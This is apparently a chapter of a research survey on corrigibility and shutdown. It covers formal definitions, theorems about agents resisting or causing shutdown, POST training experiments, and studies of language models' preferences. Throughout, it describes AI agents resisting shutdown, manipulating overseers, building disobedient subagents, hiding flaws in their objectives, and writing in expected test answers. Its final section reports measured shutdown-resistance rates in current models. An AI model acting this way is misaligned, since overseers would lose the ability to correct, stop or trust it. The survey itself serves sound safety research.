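Shutdown alignment, combined with caution, also guarantees non-negative expected utility, by almost the same proof. A practical advantage is that nobody needs to supervise the agent constantly. Sometimes the agent must also listen to the human. A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must be weakly shutdown instructable if it controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and remains suitably uncertain about what the human wants. The off-switch game relied on a similar uncertainty, which a robot can lose as it learns.

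Shutdown alignment can fail when the user's wishes change. If the user now wants the chatbot to do as it is told, the chatbot that reverses every request scores −1, while shutting it down would score 0. Alex Turner had proposed in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't get in the way of whatever people might turn out to want, a property Turner called non-obstruction. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

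Carey and Everitt made this precise by defining an agent as non-obstructive, for a given set of changes in what the human wants and how the human behaves, if $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$ after each change. They proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant.

The proof of one direction is nearly the one above. Obedience doesn't depend on what the human wants, and the change preserves vigilance by assumption, so the human still does at least as well as under shutdown. For the other direction, suppose an agent would ignore a request in some situation, however unlikely. A human who makes that request and loses $\alpha$ if the agent ignores it would be better off, for a large enough $\alpha$, if the agent shut down. The same argument applies to lapses in vigilance.

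This explains why the definition requires obedience and vigilance with probability one. It also shows how much that requirement depends on covering every imaginable human, including some with extraordinarily large losses. The theorem does not include caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

### Where the older proposals work

The framework turns the disputes of the previous sections into lists of conditions:

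| Proposal | What it produces if its conditions hold | Conditions that matter most | Cases that break them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A weakly shutdown-instructable agent | The agent can still obey after any first action that suits its work; the human stays vigilant; shutdown is always harmless | Disobedient machinery; Example 25 |
| Causal indifference | A shutdown-instructable agent | Some obedient policy exists; the chosen policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant | Example 25 |
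| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A shutdown-aligned agent | The robot can work out the human's values and knows what the human has seen | Carey's sign error; the robot with private information |

For both forms of indifference, the hardest condition to meet is that the human stays vigilant, which the proof assumes. Still, a designer can now see which condition a counterexample violates and ask whether that condition would hold in a particular application. This was much harder when each proposal had its own model and criterion for success.

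Carey and Everitt also offer a new algorithm, which maximizes any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It produces a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one exists. The proof is immediate because these three constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

### The return of human values

Vigilance and caution are value-laden because their definitions contain $U$, the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that this makes their algorithm circular. Even with the right $U$, obedience would still help if the human later changed their mind. Obedience doesn't depend on $U$, but it needs a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents.

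Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will be good enough. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, and developers could train an agent to explain the consequences of its plan. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies, and indifference methods could remove the motive to lie. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and similar penalties.

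Some of these have problems described in earlier sections. Indifference removes a motive for manipulation, but the agent in Example 25 manipulated its human for a different reason. Attainable utility preservation would probably penalize the warehouse agent for deleting the stock records, since many goals depend on them. It is less likely to account for the staff slowly forgetting how to run the warehouse themselves, which makes shutdown just as disruptive.

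Approximate vigilance looks more promising if the potential losses have a limit. Suppose the warehouse manager misses a fraction $m$ of the cases that go badly. The expected utility is $6 - 8m$, which stays positive until the manager misses three quarters of them. If a bad outcome reduced utility by 2,000 instead of 20, the expected utility would reach zero when the manager missed just 0.75% of them. To judge whether a method is good enough, a designer may therefore need only a rough idea of how often things go wrong and how bad they could get, rather than all of $U$. This still requires some knowledge of what humans value, though far less, and that knowledge is hardest to get for the systems that could do the most damage.

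### Five ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to define corrigible behaviour without the human's utility function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the off-switch game in which human and robot see different things, and lets the robot send messages. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are one set that meets the theorem's conditions, if task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1:

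| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
| Off switch | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | 5 |
| Truth | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Minus the penalty from a version of attainable utility preservation | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

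The worst a waiting robot can do is to lie, have a large impact and fail at its task, for a total of 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. The best it can do by acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting therefore wins whatever else happens. In general, if $B$ bounds the task score and $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are the weights, moving from acting to waiting gains at least

$$2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$$

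and the designer chooses $\alpha_1$ large enough to make this positive. Similar comparisons show that the best policy tells only the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Only then does it pursue the task.

This single-step theorem holds however irrational the human is and whatever each side can see, so it rules out both the robot that overrules a fallible owner and the one that bypasses a rational human because of private information. The drawback is that the robot asks before everything it does.

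### Corrigible and harmful

Nayebi also proved that being corrigible in this sense and benefiting people are logically independent. Suppose the robot's action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves every proposal. A corrigible robot waits, tells the truth, receives approval and does harm. Now suppose the action is worth slightly more than 0 and shutdown is worth 0. A robot that disables its off switch and acts at once benefits the human without being corrigible.

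The first robot meets the criterion but isn't safe, so it counts as a criterion-satisfying failure if the definition was meant to capture safety. If the definition was meant to capture responsiveness to human control, the robot has that property, and the fault lies with a human who approves everything. The 2023 definition would exclude this case because the human isn't vigilant. Nayebi restores the guarantee of benefit by assuming vigilance and caution and then applying Carey and Everitt's theorem. The human's utility function no longer appears in the robot's objectives, but it does appear in an assumption about the overseer.

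Much depends on that assumption, because the robot picks its messages to serve the task. Among true messages with minimal impact, it sends the one that leads to the highest expected task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score is slightly wrong, a warehouse robot might report that deliveries are faster and leave out that stock is going missing. Nayebi's robot only has to avoid saying anything false, whereas Carey and Everitt's definition makes the agent responsible for keeping the human vigilant.

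### More than one round

The multi-step version covers subagents, which inherit the five objectives. It also allows for mistakes in learning the scores and in planning. Without such mistakes, the theorem shows that the robot has zero chance of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step. If the mistakes are small, the theorem limits that chance, but the bounds are weak.

One difficulty is that a robot might break a rule now to gain rewards later, so each safety margin must exceed everything the robot could gain afterwards. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if the robot discounts each further round by a factor below about 1/3, and otherwise recommends clipping rewards. But under the theorem's own conditions the factor must be below 1/10, because all four safety weights count towards the possible future gain. At 1/10, the bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds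 multiplies the size of the mistakes by about 1.1 billion. Real failure rates could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

The multi-step guarantee of benefit is even weaker. It requires the worst expected task score on any safe path to be at least $B$, which is also the highest possible score. Even when that worst expected score equals $B$, the permitted error is zero.

Nayebi also considers robots whose values an attacker has overwritten. No algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops). But efficient statistical checks are possible over a fixed number of steps. The undecidability result is a limit on verification, and proving it required a definition of corrigibility precise enough to reason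 about.

### The 2026 revision

In the 2025 version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the impact penalty compared the robot's effects with a world in which nothing changed. The version presented at a workshop in January 2026 makes several repairs, one of which applies a lesson from earlier impact measures. It uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so that the robot isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway.

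The revision also penalizes the robot for changing its own objectives or getting people to change them. This protects the ranking, but it seems to conflict with wanting an agent that helps people correct it. If the robot reported a flaw in its objectives, people might fix the flaw, and the robot would incur the penalty. It would therefore have a reason not to report the flaw, since silence counts as truthful.

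Nayebi responds to the objection that true statements can mislead by arguing that the impact penalty blocks those that lead towards irreversible outcomes. The penalty does this only for outcomes that the chosen auxiliary goals register. Both versions also include the impossibility result that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can replace its reward with a much larger one. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid this result. But the weighted sum is itself a single reward, so an agent that could swap it for a larger one would still do so if it counted the new reward in the way the result assumes. This problem doesn't affect the single-step theorem because its game contains no such action.

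The claims for the framework have become more modest in one respect. The 2025 abstract called it the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility, and the paper suggested ways to compute each score for a language model. The revision calls it a complete formal solution within the off-switch game, but not a turn-key solution for current language models.

### The three definitions compared

| | 2015: Soares and colleagues | 2023: Carey and Everitt | 2025: Nayebi |
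|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines | Five requirements for a utility function | Three conditions on an agent and its human | Five ranked objectives for an agent |
| What it guarantees | Nothing yet, since the proposers knew of no solution that met all five | Non-negative expected utility; non-obstruction while the human stays vigilant | Waiting for approval, a working switch, true messages and minimal impact |
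| What it assumes | A utility-maximizing agent and a good shutdown utility function | The human's true utility function and a clear meaning of shutdown | Accurate scores, a bounded task reward and a human who approves each action |
| What it leaves out | Whether the human is informed enough to use the button | Usefulness, and manipulation that comes with enough benefit | Benefit when the human isn't vigilant; selective use of the truth |

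The 2023 definition is the clearest improvement, because it handles the earlier counterexamples and shows why each proposal failed. The 2025 definition is easier to turn into an objective for a machine, but it no longer guarantees benefit unless somebody else supplies vigilance and caution. Neither offers a way to check, without some knowledge of what people value, that the human will ask for shutdown when it matters.

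## Do the impossibility theorems about shutdown close the question?

A counterexample defeats one criterion, and researchers can then propose another. An impossibility theorem covers every agent that meets certain conditions, including agents nobody has thought of yet, so it looks like much stronger evidence for the resistance reading. But it also helps designers narrow their search, because an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions. The remaining question is whether an agent can do that and still be useful.

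### Three theorems about a button

Thornley describes agents by their preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option, however small, makes it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after a small improvement. For example, someone who cannot decide between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer will probably still be undecided if the lawyer's salary rises by £10.

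In the first theorem the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which might be 0.3, 0.01 and 0.95 respectively. There are six conditions:

- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward induction*: it predicts what would follow from each action and judges the action by that.
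- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: other things equal, it does not care whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

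Let $U$ be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button and $P$ what it expects if somebody does, and suppose it prefers $U$. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Strictly, there are three versions of $U$ and three of $P$, one for each thing the agent might have done to the button. The versions differ only in the attempt, so by the third and fourth conditions the agent is indifferent between the three versions of $U$, and likewise between the three of $P$.
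2. By transitivity, an agent that prefers one version of $U$ to one version of $P$ prefers every version of $U$ to every version of $P$.
3. By better chances, it prefers a 99% chance of $U$ to a 70% chance or a 5% chance.
4. By backward induction, it recognizes these as the results of preventing a press, leaving the button alone and causing a press. It therefore ranks prevention above both alternatives and reliably chooses it. (Option set independence is what allows preferences between pairs to settle a choice among three.)

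If the agent prefers $P$, then by the same steps it causes a press. Only an agent with no preference either way avoids both outcomes, and the second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. The theorem assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness (no preferential gaps). If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so by transitivity anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

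Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts over either a short or a long trajectory. It prefers more facts to fewer whenever the length is the same. Of the 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six, so it has a reason to care about the button in at least 30.

The first theorem assumes that interference takes no time or energy, but a real agent would have to spend both. The third theorem shows why this may not deter it. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down now and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. It must then prefer 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown. So it would give up 50 facts, and spend the resources it would have used to find them,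 to stay on for another step. In general, if an agent is patient enough to make a sacrifice of this kind for its work, it would make the same sacrifice either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. More patient agents make larger sacrifices, and they are also usually more useful.

Some of the conditions are hard to give up. An agent that violated backward induction could not think even one step ahead, and one that violated better chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would break the third condition, but Thornley doubts anyone could rely on such training. A capable agent might mislead its overseers, build a decoy button or have another agent block the real one, and training against each trick might teach it to avoid only those tricks. Armstrong's compensating reward breaks option set independence, with the consequences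 described earlier. Thornley therefore went on to explore giving up completeness.

### The price of indifference

A proof posted on an online forum shows that the bad bets accepted by indifferent agents were not peculiar to the formula. It uses two conditions. An agent satisfies *weak indifference* if it prefers one action to another whenever the first is better both when somebody presses the button and when nobody does. Such an agent never gives up utility just to change the probability of a press. An agent satisfies *sane pure bets* if, when two actions make a press equally likely, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

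In the proof's example, a war takes the place of the button. Either Northland or Southland will win, and the agent should be indifferent to which. The agent can profit by betting on the result, but a courier has to carry the bet to one of the countries. The courier is a pacifist who will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet that the king's country will lose.

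| Option | Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The agent prefers option 2 to option 1 by sane pure bets. It prefers option 3 to option 2 by weak indifference, because option 3 is better whoever wins. By the same reasoning, it prefers option 4 to option 3 and option 1 to option 4, so its preferences form a cycle. The construction works for any utility function that takes at least two values, so an agent with consistent preferences cannot satisfy all of the conditions.

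Sane pure bets may not be desirable anyway. One reader imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful research with people's cooperation or, sooner, with a virus that also made people love the AI. If neither plan carries any risk of a shutdown, the condition favours the virus, because it depends only on the probability of a press, not on how the agent brought that probability about. The proof's author concluded that researchers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways, instead of being surprised each time a proposal breaks one.

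Alex Turner found a related conflict by asking for an agent that accepts correction in *any* direction. Suppose an agent will end up in place A, B or C and is rewarded only for where it ends up. People plan to redirect it to A, but it can disable the correction and go to any of the three. Since that includes A, accepting the correction can at best tie with disabling it. For the two choices to tie whichever place people choose, all three places must carry the same reward, and then the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

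A designer could give every outcome in which people corrected the agent a higher reward than any outcome in which they didn't. But if people had no plans to correct it, the agent would have a reason to manipulate them into doing so. Turner concluded that agents with fixed, coherent preferences over outcomes cannot be corrigible in this broad sense. Turner later added a warning that the analysis treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, having come to regard this as a misconception about how training works.

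### An agent that doesn't compare lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A POST-agent that discovers facts prefers five facts to four if both trajectories are equally long. But it has no preference between a short trajectory with one fact and a long one with a thousand, and adding more facts doesn't change that. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

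Thornley argues that such an agent would not decide at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down. Whatever it does, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Thornley then adds a condition called Neutrality, which competent agents should satisfy anyway. An agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, if you don't mind which flavour of ice cream you get from the spin of a wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

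Suppose training goes wrong and the agent cares only about paperclips:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it gets more paperclips that way whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley proves that, given one further condition on how a neutral agent chooses among several options, it will never resist when resisting leaves it worse off in both cases.

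Neutrality is weak indifference applied to the time of shutdown, so the forum proof applies to it too. Thornley describes a neutral agent as acting as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown. Suppose early shutdown replaces a Northland victory, and the agent gives it a fixed weight $w$. The agent prefers option 2 to option 1 only if $w$ is below 0.45, and option 4 to option 3 only if $w$ is above 0.55. No weight meets both conditions, so it will get at least one of these bets wrong. Designers may well accept that in return for an agent that lets them switch it off.

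A great attraction of POST is that it is not value-laden. To reward it, developers only have to observe how long a trajectory lasted, and Thornley argues that such a simple condition should be easier to train than full alignment. However, the paperclip agent might still build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut it down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. That would not help in a case like Carey and Everitt's Example 25, where the agent manipulates its human for some other benefit and weakens the shutdown request as a side effect. If manipulation helps a neutral agent with its work however long its trajectory is, Neutrality gives it no reason to refrain.

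Neutrality can also leave open whether the agent resists shutdown. If the agent takes surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its power, it may expect to make many more paperclips if it resists and survives. Resisting is then better if shutdown is late and worse if it is early. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only weakly, since surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

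### What training has achieved

To train such an agent, developers reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times, with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. On run $i$, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a trajectory of this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, after three short runs another short run multiplies the reward by about 0.85 and a long one multiplies it by about 1.17. The agent cannot remember earlier runs, so it cannot take turns deliberately. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that its best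 policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as it can in either case.

They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing each of two lengths equally often). Their agents scored 0.99, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and nearly always delayed shutdown. Usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collected given the length it chose, was 0.90 for their agents and 0.94 for the ordinary-reward agents.

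Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In unfamiliar gridworlds, the networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality and were 11% to 18% more useful than ordinarily trained ones, perhaps because random choices kept them from overfitting. The language models answered written multiple-choice questions. Training lowered the probability Qwen gave the longer trajectories from 0.995 to 0.487.

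A harder test was whether the models had also learned Neutrality, for which nobody had trained them directly. In 500 new questions they could make a late shutdown more likely, at the cost of a lower score for each possible length:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

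This supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. But under the theorem, the agent never accepts a lower score to influence shutdown, and a model that picked its answers according to these probabilities would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown in control questions where doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned partly to avoid that kind of answer. In an earlier version, training a smaller Llama model reduced how often it influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

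Subagents also remain a problem. In a discussion of the results, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that POST alone guarantees nothing here, because a POST-agent will build subagents if doing so helps at every possible trajectory length. Exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. But a subagent of a different design could resist shutdown, as the construction machinery could in the 2015 example.

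### Does the danger follow from the theorems?

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows how hard it would be to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to do anything. A dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but may drop it when its owner tells it to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which people can ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes two things.

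An urgent request to shut down can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 unless it leads to a disaster worth −1,000, and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If the request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the agent wants to shut down. The request also means that preventing a button press would defy someone's wishes, so an agent that respects people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to attempted button manipulation. Thornley argues that full alignment is difficult, but Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of it and still care enough about people not to ignore an emphatic warning.

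This shows that the theorem alone cannot establish the danger, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is small. The first argument works only if the agent thinks disasters are bad and believes the human is well informed, and Carey's example of the robot with the sign error had already shown how that can fail. The second doesn't cover what the agent does before the request. An agent that dislikes defying requests may have a reason to prevent people from making them, much as a dog that drops things when told may learn to eat them where nobody can see.

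*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* builds a similar idea into the preferences themselves. It proposes that shutdown should be good when the human asks for it and bad when the human does not. With ordinary numbers, a valuable enough task could still outweigh the request, so the paper gives obeying strict priority over any task, however valuable. This requires giving up the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. But strict priority has its own drawback, because an agent that maximized expected value in this way would sacrifice any amount of work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying.

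Thorstad also criticises a theorem in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in an unfamiliar situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state to which the agent could keep returning, shutdown is no longer best for a sufficiently patient agent. With 99 such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has 99 variants that do not. Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each variant, and without it the count does not show that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. In Turner's analysis, at most a quarter of the ways to assign given rewards to outcomes favour accepting a correction, and the same objection limits what that count can predict.

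Thorstad also objects that POST can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one. A POST-agent that chooses each length half the time averages 51 coins, yet Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives it full marks, because it compares each trajectory only with others of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long trajectory increases. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley would reply that a neutral agent in the real world does not randomize like this, and can still work hard at its task whatever the length. Nobody has yet tested that experimentally. Even if it is right, such an agent would not try to stay on when people wanted it to.

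### What would close the question

The theorems would come close to proving the strongest resistance reading if every useful agent had to meet all their conditions. The best argument that an agent needs complete preferences is the money pump. Suppose a fact-finding agent with incomplete preferences has a long trajectory with five facts. It has no preference between long and short trajectories, so it may trade this one for a short one, and then trade the short one for a long trajectory with four facts. It now has a trajectory that it ranks below the one it started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself, and the theorems would then apply to it.

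Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's later choices then depend on options it has already given up. But such an agent is possible, which is all a designer needs. Whether a capable agent would keep the gaps in its preferences through further training is an empirical question that no theorem about preferences can settle.

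These results support the modest resistance reading less than one might expect, because none of the theorems shows that a definition of safe shutdown must mention human values, and POST does not mention them. The theorems do show that some of the properties people want in an agent conflict. For example, patience conflicts with a complete lack of interest in the button if the agent's preferences are complete, and indifference conflicts with good betting. A definition that requires all of these properties will fail however mature the field becomes.

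The case that the definitions are merely young rests more on the sequence of events than on any single result. In 2024 Thornley could not name a condition that designers would clearly benefit from dropping. Within two years, dropping completeness had led to a new criterion, a training method and measurable changes in language models. Cryptographers made similar use of a proof that ideal program obfuscation is impossible. But the new criterion still permits an agent that builds disobedient subagents, one of the first recorded counterexamples.

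## Do these definitions apply to the AI systems now being built?

Most of the criteria discussed so far describe an agent that has a utility function and chooses whichever action scores highest on it. Utility indifference changes that function, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds a penalty to it. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding agents, has no such function for a designer to edit. Developers train it to predict text and then adjust it according to how well its answers and actions score. This suggests a third interpretation of the failed definitions, which is that they describe the wrong kind of system, so their failures are poor evidence about whether anyone can make real systems safe.

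*The Veto Variable* lists the assumptions that an argument of the older kind needs. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy the independence axiom, which means that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them the agent prefers. Maximizing a single expected value can describe the agent's choices only if all four conditions hold. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that researchers dispute how common agents with settled goals are, and that nobody has established whether leading models represent shutdown as a loss.

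The third reading does not cover every definition in the record. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern what an agent does and what follows from it, whatever happens inside the agent, and experimenters have already trained language models to meet Thornley's condition on trajectory lengths. The reading is also not reassuring, because if the counterexamples to utility indifference don't apply to language models, the theorems about it don't either.

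### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, who helped to develop AUP, later rejected an assumption behind much of this work, including his own: that a system trained with a reward has that reward as its goal. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model in situation $s$ produces output $a$ and gets reward $r$. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

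$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model produces $a$ in situation $s$, $\eta$ is a small constant, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes $a$ more likely. The reward scales the change, and a negative reward reverses it. The finished model does not have to represent or predict the reward.

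In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no habit of seeking presses. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself might make it care about the button instead.

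In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner regrets that this confusion led him to misdirect thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking. The warning he added to his analysis of correctable agents, described in the previous section, now also appears above an early post proposing AUP. Like Thorstad, he also attacks arguments that count possible goals. Neural networks trained on a sample of four-digit sums learn to add in practice, but the same kind of counting would predict that they fail on new sums, because nearly all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers elsewhere.

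Turner's argument shows that a reward function is not automatically a model's utility function, but the model might still have one. The robot in the example has a goal and protects it from being changed, which is the motive that creates the shutdown problem. Designers are now worse off in one respect, because Armstrong's method needed someone who could evaluate and change the agent's utility function, and nobody can do that to a goal that training produced and no one can locate. Designers could adjust the reward instead, but theorems about agents that maximize the reward would no longer apply to the model they got. For example, the neural networks trained on Thornley's condition would have earned the most reward by being completely neutral, yet they fell well short of complete neutrality in unfamiliar gridworlds.

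Turner now thinks reward-seeking is somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward. He still expects that ordinary training will not make reward a model's main goal. Developers usually see a different kind of misbehaviour, in which a model asked for a working program may instead write in the answers that the automatic tests expect. The program passes the tests without working, which is a criterion-satisfying failure that can occur even if the model is not seeking reward.

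### Are capable models becoming more like the idealized agent?

One reply to the third reading is that the idealized agent describes where AI is heading. Turner's memo concerned models trained with light reinforcement learning. When a reader asked about training models for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, Turner answered, "You train for agency, you might well get agency".

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of such a trend. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. Larger models chose more decisively, and a utility function fitted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Mazeika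 and colleagues treat this decisiveness as a sign of completeness, the condition that Thornley wants agents to violate.

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is a fairly weak test, however. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. The table gives the share of these comparisons in which a better version never did worse:

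| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a single drop from 50% to 48% across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, and giving models time to reason made more difference than their size.

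A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to which outcomes it will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utility functions that predicted about 94% of seven models' choices on new pairs. They then set writing tasks and told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. In 51.2% of cases, no better than chance, blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly. Urging a model to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%. Models did write worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so consequences sometimes mattered, but an agent that maximized the fitted utility function should also have written better for the outcomes it ranked highly.

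In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Bigger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

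The share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't measure how safe the model is. Suppose a model scores 1 when it obeys a shutdown request and 0 when it refuses. If it refuses at random 2% of the time, its mean squared error is 0.02, and 98% of that is variance. Those refusals may not be harmless noise, because the model might pursue its task competently in every run where it refuses.

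Developers are also training models to be more coherent. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that makes models respond identically to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. It reports that the characters models adopt still drift over long sessions, and argues that working in teams will add pressure for models to be predictable, since other agents have to plan around them. Making models larger seems unlikely to produce the idealized agent by itself, but deliberate training could work better. Developers have commercial reasons to try it, so it would be unwise to rely on models staying incoherent.

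### Telling a language model to stop

A model can resist shutdown without being coherent in general. It only needs a goal of finishing its current task. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues described at the start, models faced shutdown partway through a set of mathematics problems, and the most capable ones usually kept working.

An instruction to comply with shutdown made much less difference to Grok 4 than to OpenAI's models. According to Thorstad, telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate of resistance only from 72% to 67%, though telling it to put shutdown above every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. Thorstad cautions that no model's task would have caused significant harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

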